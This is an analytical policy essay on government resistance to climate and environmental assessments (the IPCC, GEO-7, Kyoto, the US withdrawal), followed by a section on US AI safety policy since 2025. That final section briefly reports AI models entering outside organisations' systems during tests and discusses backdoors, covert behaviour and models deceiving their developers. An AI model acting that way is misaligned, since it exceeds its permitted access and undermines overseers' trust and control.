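Thirteen years earlier, a similar attack had come before a successful negotiation. In May 1996, the Global Climate Coalition, an industry lobby group, publicly accused the IPCC of "scientific cleansing" over changes Benjamin Santer had made to his chapter after the Madrid session. In June, the physicist Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that he had never seen a more disturbing corruption of peer review. Seitz had taken no part in the assessment. Santer and his colleagues replied that the chapter still discussed the uncertainties at length.

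A month after Seitz's article, ministers met in Geneva for the annual UN climate conference. The United States said for the first time that it would support binding targets, and most ministers backed a declaration that endorsed the second assessment. Saudi Arabia and several other countries objected, so the conference took note of the declaration without adopting it. The attack on Santer did not delay the Kyoto Protocol, which governments adopted in December 1997, on the schedule they had set in Berlin.

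Climategate also does not explain why the United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol. In July 1997, the Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution opposing any treaty that would seriously harm the US economy or limit the emissions of rich countries alone. Strong supporters of climate science were among the senators who voted for it.

### Whether attacks on scientists delay treaties

Critics accused leading scientists of dishonesty before both Kyoto and Copenhagen, when negotiations were already under way and governments had well-established interests. Only the Kyoto talks met their deadline. The United States backed binding targets soon after the attack on Santer, but before Copenhagen, Congress had failed to pass the law that would have made US promises credible. Neither attack visibly changed the terms of the agreement.

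Two famous cases cannot rule out a slower effect. If an attack kept an issue off the agenda, there would be no negotiating record to study. Attacks may also discourage scientists from taking part in assessments or make them more cautious. Jones and other scientists received death threats, and Jones said he had considered suicide. The clearest institutional result of the 2009 and 2010 controversies was a change in how the IPCC works, which had more to do with the glacier error than with the emails.

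When a government that already opposes a treaty attacks the scientists, this is therefore only weak evidence that the treaty will fail. Saudi Arabia, for example, had good reason to use the emails whatever they contained. If India or China had cited them when withdrawing a pledge, or if American senators who had supported the climate bill had cited them as a reason to oppose it, that would have been much stronger evidence.

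## Case histories of blocking, delay and withdrawal

Governments that dislike a scientific assessment can refuse to approve its summary, delay its publication or stop taking part, without having to discredit its authors. Some governments have done each of these since 2018. Governments can also accept the science and still reject a treaty, as the United States did in 2001.

### A Global Environment Outlook without a summary

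The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) published the seventh Global Environment Outlook (GEO-7) on 9 December 2025, but governments could not agree on a summary for policymakers. They had negotiated one for every earlier edition. The series began in 1997 and covers the whole environment, including climate, biodiversity, pollution and waste. GEO-7 is more than 1,200 pages long, and 287 scientists from 82 countries worked on it.

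Delegates met in Nairobi for five days in late October to approve the summary. AFP's *Fight over fossil fuels nixes key text of UN environment report* (2025) explains that UN rules require consensus for this step, so any government could block the text by maintaining an objection. A footnote recording the dissent would hardly have worked, because several governments objected and one of them rejected most of the report.

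According to minutes seen by AFP, the United States and Saudi Arabia opposed references to phasing out fossil fuels. Other governments disagreed with passages on gender, conflict and environmentally harmful subsidies. The Energy Mix's *U.S., Other Petrostates 'Hijack the Process', Derail Consensus on UN Environment Report* (2026) also names Russia and Iran as opponents but does not link either to a particular passage.

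The United States did very little negotiating. Robert Watson, who co-chaired the report and has led the UN's science panels on climate and biodiversity, said the Americans stayed away until the end. They then joined by teleconference and said they could not agree with most of the report, including the parts on climate change, biodiversity, fossil fuels, plastics and subsidies. UNEP's director, Inger Andersen, put it more gently, telling AFP that the United States was "quite quiet" and spoke only at the end. A blanket objection in the last hours gives the authors nothing to offer in return, unlike a request for a softer verb, which usually comes from a delegation that wants a text it can accept.

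The scientists would not change their findings to win over the objectors. Watson told reporters that the world clearly had to eliminate fossil fuels over the coming decades, and that the report's plan depended on "a total transformation of our energy system". A summary that left this out would have misrepresented the report's chapters, and an approved summary is useful only if readers can trust that it matches the chapters.

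GEO-7 aimed to give governments practical guidance on "transformative policies". A call to phase out fossil fuels is partly a choice among policies, which a government may fairly dispute, and Andersen defended the right of states to disagree. But that does not justify the objectors' refusal to accept almost anything the report said about climate change or the loss of species.

The United Kingdom, replying on behalf of 28 other countries, complained of "diversion attempts to question the scientific nature of this process" and said that "science is not negotiable", without naming any government. The dispute continued in December, when the UN Environment Assembly, which oversees UNEP, met in Nairobi. The European Union and Mexico regretted that there was no approved summary. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 1–12 December 2025* (2025) records that delegates could not agree on how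 to mention GEO-7 in UNEP's strategy for the next four years, so they left it out. However, ministers welcomed GEO-7's launch in their closing declaration.

No treaty clearly suffered as a result. The assembly still adopted 11 resolutions, and no treaty talks were on hold for GEO-7. Negotiations on a plastics treaty had collapsed in August 2025, two months before delegates met to approve the summary, because oil-producing countries opposed it. In October, American pressure helped delay a vote on an emissions price for global shipping. The simplest explanation is that governments with an interest in selling oil resisted both the treaties and the summary. If so, the failure in Nairobi confirmed those governments' positions but added little to what forecasters could already learn from the treaty talks.

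### Refusing to "welcome" a finished report

Governments can also resist an assessment after they have approved it. When they adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, they asked the IPCC for a special report on 1.5°C of warming, and in October 2018 they approved its summary line by line. Two months later, at the climate summit in Katowice, Poland, most governments wanted to "welcome" the report, which would have implied some approval of its contents. The United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait would agree only to "note" it, or acknowledge that it existed.

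The summit's scientific advisory body had to decide by consensus, and its session ended with no agreed wording. Ministers later compromised by welcoming the report's "timely completion" and inviting governments to use it. This allowed the other governments to keep the word "welcome" while the four governments avoided endorsing the findings.

The dispute came too late to affect the text of the report, and it did not stop the negotiations. At the same summit, governments adopted most of the detailed rules for carrying out the Paris Agreement. Three years later, in the Glasgow Climate Pact, they recognised that holding warming to 1.5°C would require cutting carbon dioxide emissions by 45 per cent between 2010 and 2030, a figure that came from the special report. The United States had a new president by then, but Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait also joined the consensus, although their interests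 had not changed. Their refusal in 2018 was a poor guide to what they would accept in 2021, perhaps because the pact let each country decide how much of the cut to make.

### Six sessions without a timetable

Governments have failed at six sessions to set dates for the seventh assessment's three main reports, first in Istanbul in January 2024 and then in Sofia, Hangzhou, Lima, Bangkok and Addis Ababa. According to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the standoff, governments took between seven months and just under two years to settle the timetable for each of the six earlier assessments. The seventh began in July 2023, so they have now spent almost three and a half years on its timetable. Øvrebø (2026) writes in *FNs klimapanel stopper ikke opp*, a Norwegian news report, that governments used to follow the scientists' scheduling advice routinely.

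The argument is about the second global stocktake, which has three phases. Governments and others began submitting information in November 2026. Technical discussions run from June 2027 to June 2028. Governments then negotiate the conclusions, which they are due to adopt at COP33 in November 2028 and which should guide the next round of national climate targets.

Bill Hare, who heads the research institute Climate Analytics, told Carbon Brief that IPCC authors attended the workshops of the first stocktake, which ended in 2023, and pushed back on governments' arguments. In his view, they established that national pledges fell well short of the 1.5°C goal and that cutting emissions was relatively cheap. A government that expects pressure to do more therefore has a reason to prefer a stocktake without IPCC authors.

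By the end of the session in Addis Ababa in October 2026, delegates had reduced seven possible schedules to the four that Bomzan lists.

| Option | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

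Options 1 and 4 would deliver all three reports before COP33, but only the physical science report would arrive before the technical discussions end in June. Governments would receive the other two while already negotiating the conclusions. Antigua and Barbuda had proposed finishing all the reports by April 2028, which would have avoided this problem, but that schedule did not make the final list. Matti Goldberg, a former official at the UN climate secretariat, told Carbon Brief that it was "already kind of late" and that some governments would say they had no time to consider such large reports. Even if supporters of a faster schedule prevail, they would therefore gain less than seemed likely in 2024.

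The delegates in Addis Ababa had no working group on the timetable until the second day, and serious bargaining began only on the day before the session was due to end. The meeting overran, and many delegations from the poorest countries and small island states had to leave, as Varadhan reports. Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, then suspended it. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the session quotes Skea calling it a "profound disappointment". He had warned beforehand that the reports could be ready for the stocktake only if governments chose a schedule by the end of 2026. Governments have put off that choice until March 2027.

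### How the timetable held up the budget

Until 2026, the Panel avoided a crisis by planning one year at a time. Authors could start work because the early steps were the same under every proposed schedule. From 2027, the schedules put author meetings and reviews on different dates, so a full budget for that year would favour the supporters of one schedule. Some governments objected to budget proposals for this reason.

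Fabrice Lambert, a Chilean delegate, said that the IPCC's secretariat is not allowed to spend its existing funds without an agreed budget. Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is 'unprecedented' in IPCC history* (2025) put the IPCC's trust fund at 17.8 million Swiss francs at the start of 2025, with contributions falling. The immediate danger in late 2026 was therefore that the secretariat would lose permission to spend, although the fund was also shrinking.

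At December's three-day online session, governments agreed on only a partial budget for 2027. Skea called it a "severe compromise", according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on that meeting. Carbon Brief journalist Robert McSweeney had heard that it covers work up to the March session in Singapore and leaves later milestones undecided. Governments could therefore have the same argument again within months, with less time to settle it.

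The online format also caused a dispute. More than 30 African governments had warned the secretariat beforehand about unreliable electricity and internet connections. Hamid Abakar Souleymane, a negotiator for Chad, told Carbon Brief that fewer than ten African countries managed to take part.

### Obstruction or a fair complaint

The governments that want more time include India, Kenya, Saudi Arabia, Russia and China. They argue mainly that a tight schedule favours countries with large scientific establishments. Authors from developing countries made up only 31 per cent of authors in the fifth assessment and 35 per cent in the sixth, according to *Between urgency and inclusion* (Mohite, 2025). Researchers in poorer countries also find it harder to publish in the journals that IPCC authors rely on, so a later deadline for new research would allow more of these researchers' work to be included.

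Reviewing drafts adds to the burden. Experts and governments sent more than 70,000 comments on the sixth assessment. In a small ministry, the people who review a draft may also be writing part of it. Kenya called a slower timetable a "great equaliser". Patricia Nying'uro, Kenya's contact person for the IPCC, said the faster timetable left developing countries too little time to do research, publish it and contribute properly.

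India also argues that the stocktake is "extraneous" to the IPCC, which has no formal rule requiring it to match the Paris Agreement's calendar. This is a reasonable reading of the record. Bomzan notes that the Panel discussed the mismatch between its own cycles and the five-yearly stocktake as early as 2017, and that the group it set up to find a solution ended in deadlock. However, IPCC rules call for the Panel to coordinate its sessions with related international meetings as far as possible. In the conclusions of the first stocktake, governments including India and Saudi Arabia also agreed by consensus to invite the IPCC to consider how best to align its work with later stocktakes.

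Critics reply that many of the countries with the least capacity want the reports sooner. *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026) reports that the groups representing small island states and the least developed countries both pushed for publication by 2028. Vanuatu argued that late reports would also exclude poor countries, by depriving them of information before important negotiations. Youba Sokona, a former IPCC vice-chair and a prominent voice for developing countries, also called for a faster schedule. These positions would be surprising if lack of staff were the main reason for wanting a delay.

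At the Lima session in October 2025, the scientists leading the reports offered a compromise that lengthened the review periods and moved approval of the impacts report from June to July 2028 and of the mitigation report from July to September. Opponents then objected that reviews would overlap with one another and with UN climate meetings. Antigua and Barbuda thought some of the objections were aimed "more at delay than progress". But a government's refusal of the compromise does not prove that its complaint was insincere, because one or two extra months is a small concession if it has asked for most of a year.

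Several people who followed the talks think both descriptions are true. Lindsey Fielder-Cook, who observed the Lima session for the Quaker UN Office, said the blocking governments had "serious and genuine concerns" about fairness in climate modelling, but she suspected they were also using complaints about capacity and timing to hide motives they would not state in public. Kari De Pryck, who studies the IPCC, told Carbon Brief that "clearly, there is obstruction" but that some of the comments on inclusion were legitimate. According to a Climate Home story carried by PINA, a Pacific news service, three delegates believed that China and some other countries feared the findings would increase pressure on them to cut emissions. The delegates were anonymous and may have been on the other side of the dispute, so their account deserves limited weight.

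The motives probably differ by country. Saudi Arabia has tried to weaken IPCC findings since the 1990s, and a delay suits its interests regardless of its reviewers' circumstances. Kenya sells little oil and has less to gain from a weak stocktake, so its complaint is easier to believe. India could be sincerely concerned about participation and also want to avoid pressure over coal.

Whatever the motives, the long dispute has hurt participation. Carbon Brief's *IPCC report timeline still undecided after 'most difficult' meeting in China* describes how the Hangzhou session in early 2025 ran more than 30 hours over time and many small delegations missed the final decisions. The same happened in Addis Ababa. Each further session also costs money that a poor country could have spent reviewing drafts. More time would help reviewers, but nine or ten extra months seem unlikely to do much about the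 shortage of published research from poorer countries, which comes from a lack of funding and access to journals. The mitigation group has already made faster progress by selecting more people from developing countries, who make up 52 per cent of its authors for the seventh assessment.

A late assessment would weaken the stocktake without stopping it. Governments could still cite UNEP's annual reports on emissions, analysis by the International Energy Agency and the IPCC's special report on cities, planned for March 2027. None of these would cover the full range of climate science in text that governments had approved line by line, so a reluctant government could more easily dismiss them. Goldberg expects that timely reports would put "much higher pressure" on governments to strengthen their message but would not change the interests that shape the negotiations.

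### The American withdrawal

The United States stopped taking part in the IPCC well before it announced it was leaving. In February 2025, the Trump administration refused to let officials travel to the session in Hangzhou. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025* (2025) notes that this was the first American absence in the Panel's history. The United States also missed the Lima session that October.

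On 7 January 2026, President Donald Trump signed a memorandum ordering the United States to withdraw from 66 international bodies and agreements. These included the IPCC, its biodiversity counterpart IPBES and the UN climate convention. No other country has announced that it would leave the convention. For UN bodies, the memorandum defines withdrawal as ending participation or funding as far as the law permits.

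The convention is a treaty, and a country ceases to be a member one year after it gives written notice. It then also leaves the Paris Agreement, which the United States was already quitting under an order of January 2025. The IPCC, by contrast, has no exit procedure. In reply to the announcement, it said that participation was voluntary and open to every member of the UN or the World Meteorological Organization, "with or without a formal announcement".

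The loss of US funding matters, although the sums are small for a group of governments. The United States has provided about 30 per cent of all voluntary contributions to the IPCC since 1988, or roughly $67 million, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the withdrawal. In 2024 it gave around $1.8 million, while Germany, the next largest donor, gave $383,000, according to Harvey and Schonhardt (2026), in *The IPCC said humans cause climate change*. The United States gave nothing in 2025. Other countries increased their payments when the first Trump administration cut its contribution in 2017, and they could do so again.

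The staffing cuts are harder to reverse. NASA ended the contract for the team that supports the mitigation report. The previous administration had promised that team about $1.5 million a year. NASA also abolished the post of its chief scientist, Katherine Calvin, who co-chairs the working group responsible for the report. Delegates in Hangzhou still agreed on the outlines of all three reports without the Americans.

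American scientists are still writing IPCC reports. The US government nominated nobody, so a group of universities nominated 282 people, of whom the IPCC accepted 63. Carbon Brief counts 55 authors at American institutions, but the difference may just come from counting by workplace rather than nationality. Charities are paying for some of the American authors' travel. But far fewer scientists from federal agencies volunteered, because they felt they could not take the role. Peter Haas's theory of expert influence depends heavily on scientists like them.

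As things stand, the US government will have no say in the wording of the next summaries. It gave up this influence voluntarily and could regain it by sending a delegation, which it has the right to do for as long as it belongs to the UN. It could do so with little notice. The United States also skipped most of the GEO-7 process, then joined by teleconference and helped to block the summary.

The timetable also affects whether the United States might return. A new American president takes office in January 2029. If governments approve all three summaries in 2028, the current administration will decide whether to attend. Under option 3, the summaries on impacts and mitigation would come up for approval after the new president takes office, and the new administration might take part.

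The United States would lose more power to object by leaving the climate convention, because it could attend the talks only as an observer and could no longer block a consensus. Climate specialists disagree about whether this would help the remaining countries. Jake Schmidt of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, expects better results because the Trump administration "would have only messed things up", though he accepts that slow-moving countries could use a long American absence as an excuse. Sue Biniaz, a former US negotiator who helped draft the Paris Agreement, points out that the Americans often brokered compromises, and thinks their absence could make agreement harder.

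The United States can still put pressure on international bodies after withdrawing from them. In 2025, the administration threatened tariffs and visa restrictions against countries and negotiators who supported a plan to cut emissions from shipping. The International Maritime Organization, which was considering the plan, is not among the bodies the United States said it would leave.

Lawyers disagree about how hard it would be to rejoin the convention, which the Senate approved unanimously in 1992. Some believe that this consent still stands and that a future president could rejoin within about 90 days. Others think the Senate would have to vote again, and the required two-thirds majority looks out of reach. No court has settled this question, or whether a president may leave such a treaty without the Senate's approval.

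The withdrawal is strong evidence of American policy, but the government had revealed most of that policy a year earlier. Robert Kopp, who helped write the sixth assessment, told Harvey and Schonhardt that the administration was not going to negotiate on climate anyway, "so maybe it doesn't matter much". The administration has also dismissed hundreds of scientists who were working on the next US national assessment, then invited critics of mainstream climate science to write it.

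### Agreeing with the science and rejecting Kyoto

In 2001 the United States examined the IPCC's findings, largely accepted them and still refused to join the Kyoto Protocol. In March of that year, when the IPCC was about to complete its third assessment, President George W. Bush wrote a letter opposing the protocol and citing gaps in scientific knowledge. He also objected that the protocol exempted most of the world, including China and India, and would harm the American economy.

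In May 2001, the White House asked the US National Academy of Sciences what was certain and uncertain in climate science, and whether the IPCC's summaries differed in substance from the full reports. The academy's research council appointed 11 scientists, including Richard Lindzen, a well-known sceptic of alarming forecasts. They produced *Climate Change Science* (2001) in about a month.

The committee agreed that greenhouse gases from human activities were warming the planet. It said the IPCC's main conclusion, that these gases had probably caused most of the warming of the previous 50 years, accurately reflected scientific opinion, but added that natural variation might account for a significant part of the change. On the White House's other question, the committee found that the summary for policymakers emphasized uncertainty less than the full report did. But the American lead authors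 it consulted said that nobody had changed the summary without the consent of the scientists in charge of the chapters, and that most of the changes mattered little.

Bush cited the review in a speech on 11 June and accepted that human activity was largely responsible for the increase in greenhouse gases, but he also called Kyoto "fatally flawed" and repeated his objections to its cost and its exemption for developing countries. The scientific argument for rejecting the treaty had weakened since March, but he did not change his decision. One would expect this if doubt about the science had never been his main reason, and the Senate's unanimous vote in 1997 also supports this interpretation.

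Bush rejected the protocol before asking for the review, which limits what the case can show. A government finds it harder to reverse a public decision than to make a different one at the start. Still, he commissioned the review himself from his own country's leading scientists. If they could not change the policy, growing agreement among foreign experts would have been even less likely to change it.

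The other countries went ahead without the United States. Kyoto could take effect only if the countries that joined accounted for at least 55 per cent of industrialised countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The American share was about 36 per cent, so almost every other large emitter had to join. In July 2001, the remaining governments gave Japan, Canada and Russia generous credit for their forests, partly to keep them in. Russia's ratification brought the protocol into force in 2005. The American exit thus weakened the treaty by removing the largest emitter and by letting other countries demand more in return for staying.

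### Comparing the cases

| Case | Route | Effect on the text | Effect on the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyoto, 2001 | Rejection despite scientific agreement | None | The United States stayed out, and the protocol took effect in 2005 with weaker terms |
| 1.5°C report, 2018 | Refusal to welcome an approved report | None on the report, but weaker wording in the summit's decision | None visible, since governments adopted most of the Paris rules at the same summit |
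| GEO-7, 2025 | Blocking the summary | No approved summary, but the full report appeared | None visible, since no treaty depended on it |
| IPCC timetable, 2024 to 2026 | Delay | None so far, as authors are still drafting | Unknown, but two of the three reports may miss the 2028 stocktake |
| US withdrawal, from 2025 | Leaving the process | No American government say in the wording unless it returns | Lost funding and a departing major emitter, with the effect on other countries unclear |

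The five cases in the table cannot establish whether fights over assessments rarely or often hurt treaties, because the table includes only assessments that governments fought over. Without knowing how often assessments that governments approved quietly led to a treaty, nobody can say whether the disputed ones did worse.

The five cases also overlap. All involve fossil fuels, and the United States was a leading objector in four and Saudi Arabia in three. They are more like episodes in one long dispute than five separate ones. Two are unfinished, and one decision in Singapore could change the entry for the IPCC timetable.

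The biggest difficulty is that the same interest can lead a government both to attack the assessment and to oppose the treaty. A government that depends on oil revenue has reason to block a summary and to reject limits on emissions. The two will then tend to occur together even if blocking the summary has no effect on the negotiations.

Researchers could do better by listing every major assessment in advance, including the uneventful ones, and comparing those in which governments had similar stakes. They would learn most from a report delayed for reasons unrelated to any government's interests. The pandemic delayed the IPCC's sixth assessment, but the reports still arrived in time for the first global stocktake, so researchers cannot use this case to learn what happens when a stocktake goes ahead without them.

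## The US turn away from “AI safety” since 2025

At a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union warned that advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". President Joe Biden's administration announced a US AI Safety Institute there to test the most capable models. Donald Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI on the day he returned to office in January 2025. American officials have since presented AI to other governments mainly as an opportunity, but by mid-2026 the Trump administration was asking companies for access to their models before release.

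### From Paris to Delhi

Vice President JD Vance set out the new approach on 11 February 2025 at the AI Action Summit in Paris. He began by saying "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety" and that he wanted to talk about "AI opportunity" instead, according to the Washington Examiner's *JD Vance praises AI as ‘most promising’ technology seen ‘in generations’*. The law firm Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) lists his four priorities as American leadership, light regulation, AI free of ideological bias, and growth that helps workers.

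CIO Dive quotes Vance asking for "international regulatory regimes that foster the creation of AI technology rather than strangle it", so he did not reject all international rules. But the United States did not sign the summit's closing statement, which more than 70 governments and organisations supported, including China and the EU. The refusal is weak evidence of a turn against safety. The statement was mostly about inclusive and sustainable AI, and Britain also declined to sign, partly because it thought the text neglected national security.

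On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). The center stayed within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, and would still test models under voluntary agreements with developers. It also gained the job of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

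Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risks and public accountability to speed and global competition. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, was more hopeful and saw the institute's core mission continuing under a new name. Both were partly right. The testing survived, but an office ordered to resist foreign regulation is unlikely to help write international rules.

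Yoshua Bengio told the UN Security Council on 24 September 2025 that nobody knew how to control the most advanced AI reliably and that humans could lose control of it permanently, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, thanked Bengio, then listed "so-called existential risk" among the "ideological fixations" that he said endanger progress. He also rejected all efforts by international bodies to govern AI centrally. China's representative wanted the UN to play the central role and AI to remain under human control. Axios (2025) warned that if an AI disaster happened, the United States might be outside any global agreement on dealing with it.

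Kratsios took the same position in Delhi in February 2026: "We totally reject global governance of AI" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). He complained that the UN's new dialogue on AI maintained "a general atmosphere of fear". The United States also voted against the UN's AI panel and did not back the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*.

### The administration's reasons

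In Delhi, Kratsios compared AI to nuclear power, which he said the world had left unused for decades out of fear. He argued that a focus on "speculative risks" protects established companies and keeps developing countries out of the AI economy. Large companies can indeed afford lawyers and audits more easily than new competitors.

His second argument was about sovereignty. He thought AI governance "must be local" because people's needs differ from country to country. He described international efforts as either symbolic or a sacrifice of self-determination, and warned that governments could use centralised power over AI for "tyrannical control". He did support national rules to protect children, workers and intellectual property, and said safeguards were necessary to earn public trust.

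These are serious arguments. Excessive caution about nuclear power did cause harm, and a global authority over AI could abuse its power. But the case for local rules is much stronger for AI in schools or hospitals than for cyberattacks and engineered diseases, which can start in one country and harm people in another. Governments can also make commitments to each other without creating a central authority.

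Preferring national rules to a treaty is not politicization, and neither was Bush's rejection of the Kyoto Protocol. Kratsios came closer when he called a risk ideological, because he dismissed it without answering any of the evidence in Bengio's briefing. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* links the American rejection of global governance to this scepticism about large-scale risks.

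The United States also has a strong commercial interest in avoiding limits on AI. Kratsios told the Delhi summit that the four largest American AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure that year, and he offered to help other countries buy American technology. Like an oil exporter in the climate talks, the United States would bear much of the cost of any limits, whatever its officials believe about the danger.

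### Access to unreleased models

The administration's domestic policy became more cautious in 2026. In May, CAISI announced agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before deployment (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). Anthropic and OpenAI had signed agreements in 2024, when the center was still called the AI Safety Institute.

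Trump was due to sign an order on advanced AI on 21 May but cancelled the event because he disliked the text. Fortune (2026) reports that he did not want to endanger the American lead over China. On 2 June he signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026).

Under the order, federal agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, whom the government helps to choose. Developers take part voluntarily, and the order rules out using these provisions to create a licence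 or approval requirement.

Tanner and colleagues note that the order gives the government no stated purpose for the 30 days beyond identifying covered models. It puts the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency in charge and gives NIST only a consulting role, so the new process might not use CAISI's tests. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that officials finalised the framework in August but did not publish it. An August article in Fortune (2026) describes reported plans to keep submitted models in high-security environments and limit their use by the developer's own staff.

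A voluntary system can still put pressure on companies. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) asked whether the government might use early access to win concessions from developers. By July, foreign governments were worried about what Tanner and colleagues call the US government's "hold" on the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Kerry, a co-author, had called the same action an "embargo" in the title of an earlier piece. If the government can hold back a model, developers may not feel free to refuse a request for access.

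A national security memorandum followed on 5 June. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the memorandum replaced a Biden memorandum that had imposed "ideological mandates", and companies now need approval to disable or modify an AI system that American forces depend on. The new memorandum also orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly restrict how the government uses their products. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees a "more cautious, custodial stance" in the two directives. That description fits the executive order better than the memorandum, which deals at least as much with the government's control over its suppliers as with human control over AI.

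On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), the audits would be independent, and Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. He also told agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making the commitments binding.

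### Which risks stayed in US policy

Biden's 2023 order singled out AI models that could help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. The table compares the order with the Commerce Department's 2025 statement about CAISI and Trump's 2026 order.

| Risk | Biden's order, 2023 | CAISI statement, 2025 | Executive Order 14409, 2026 |
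|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Named | Named | Named, and the only subject of the classified tests |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Named | Named | Not named |
| Theft of AI technology | Named | Not named | Named |
| Loss of human control | Named | Not named | Not named |
| Discrimination by AI systems | Named | Not named | Not named |

CAISI still has the job of testing for biological weapons risk, so the gap there matters less than it may seem. But the administration deliberately dropped discrimination as a concern. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it told NIST to remove references to diversity, misinformation and climate change from its guidance on managing AI risks.

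Loss of control is harder to classify. The Commerce Department told CAISI to look for backdoors and "covert, malicious behavior", but only in AI systems from rival countries. An American model that deceived its developers would pose a similar technical problem. The Action Plan called for research on controlling AI systems and understanding how they work, so loss of control remained a research topic even though neither later document names it as a danger.

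AI safety may also be returning through cybersecurity, because a government that dislikes talk of existential risk can still treat a model that breaks into computers without being told to as a security problem. The Straits Times lists protections against "unintended system access" among the companies' September commitments, which could cover such break-ins. Anthropic had disclosed four incidents that summer in which its models entered outside organisations' systems during tests.

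### Other governments and rival groups

Britain also dropped the word "safety". Three days after Vance's speech in Paris, it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Despite the new name, the institute kept studying loss of control.

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it at a conference in Shanghai a year later. Chinese officials present it as a way to help countries develop their own AI. Speakers at a July 2026 discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues noted that no Western countries and few African ones had signed, and called the organisation more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. Some participants pointed out that Chinese AI law already uses risk categories from the international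 safety reports. China may therefore accept much of the reports' assessment while using the organisation mainly to gain influence.

The American counterpart is Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of computer chips, AI technology and rare earths. Ten new partners, including the EU, Germany and the Netherlands, joined at a summit in Washington in June 2026, bringing the total to 24. The United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. Pax Silica's founding declaration is not binding, and several participants in the July discussion questioned what the initiative had to offer without a public plan.

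Governments have been willing to sign documents about AI in both groups, but neither group has produced limits on dangerous models. Membership is a poor measure of support for a safety treaty because it includes countries that wanted chips, investment or a good relationship with a great power.

The United States still takes part in some international discussions. It belongs to the G7, whose leaders agreed in June 2026 on measures to protect children online, including "safety-by-design". In July it sent a White House adviser to the first UN dialogue on AI governance, although it had stopped sending delegates to the IPCC. The adviser spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty.

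Britain now wants a broader agreement. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered Britain as an honest broker. *Trump praises new British PM Andy Burnham* (Lawless, 2026) reports that in September Burnham warned the UN General Assembly about unconstrained AI and had a friendly first meeting with Trump on the same day. In a Prime Minister's Office announcement on 30 November, Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Britain will pursue the compact during its 2027 G20 presidency.

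The proposal overlaps with the audits and board oversight that American companies agreed to in September. Britain's difficulty is that Trump may be willing to ask for audits at home but not to promise other governments that they will happen.

### Pressure at home

American voters are more worried about AI than Vance's speech would suggest. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64 per cent of adults said AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and only 8 per cent said it was developing too slowly. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development. The bill has little chance while Trump is president, because Congress would need two-thirds majorities to override a veto. The poll is better evidence of a lasting change than the bill, since concern in both parties could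 outlive this administration. But voters who want slower development do not necessarily want an international treaty.

Some states have gone further than the federal government. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, requires developers to report serious incidents, including any loss of control that kills or injures someone. Tanner and colleagues write that its reporting rules draw partly on a pre-2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, so an international assessment can influence American law without a treaty. The administration had wanted to override state AI laws, but Davis Wright Tremaine notes that Executive Order 14409 does not mention doing so.

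### Words, policy or forum

The US record since 2025 could reflect a change in the government's wording, its policy or where it makes commitments. If only the wording changed, the government would still test for the same dangers and would sign a suitable agreement that left out the word "safety". If policy changed, it would no longer act on some of those dangers. If the change was mainly in where it makes commitments, it would accept some at home or among chosen partners that it refused at the UN.

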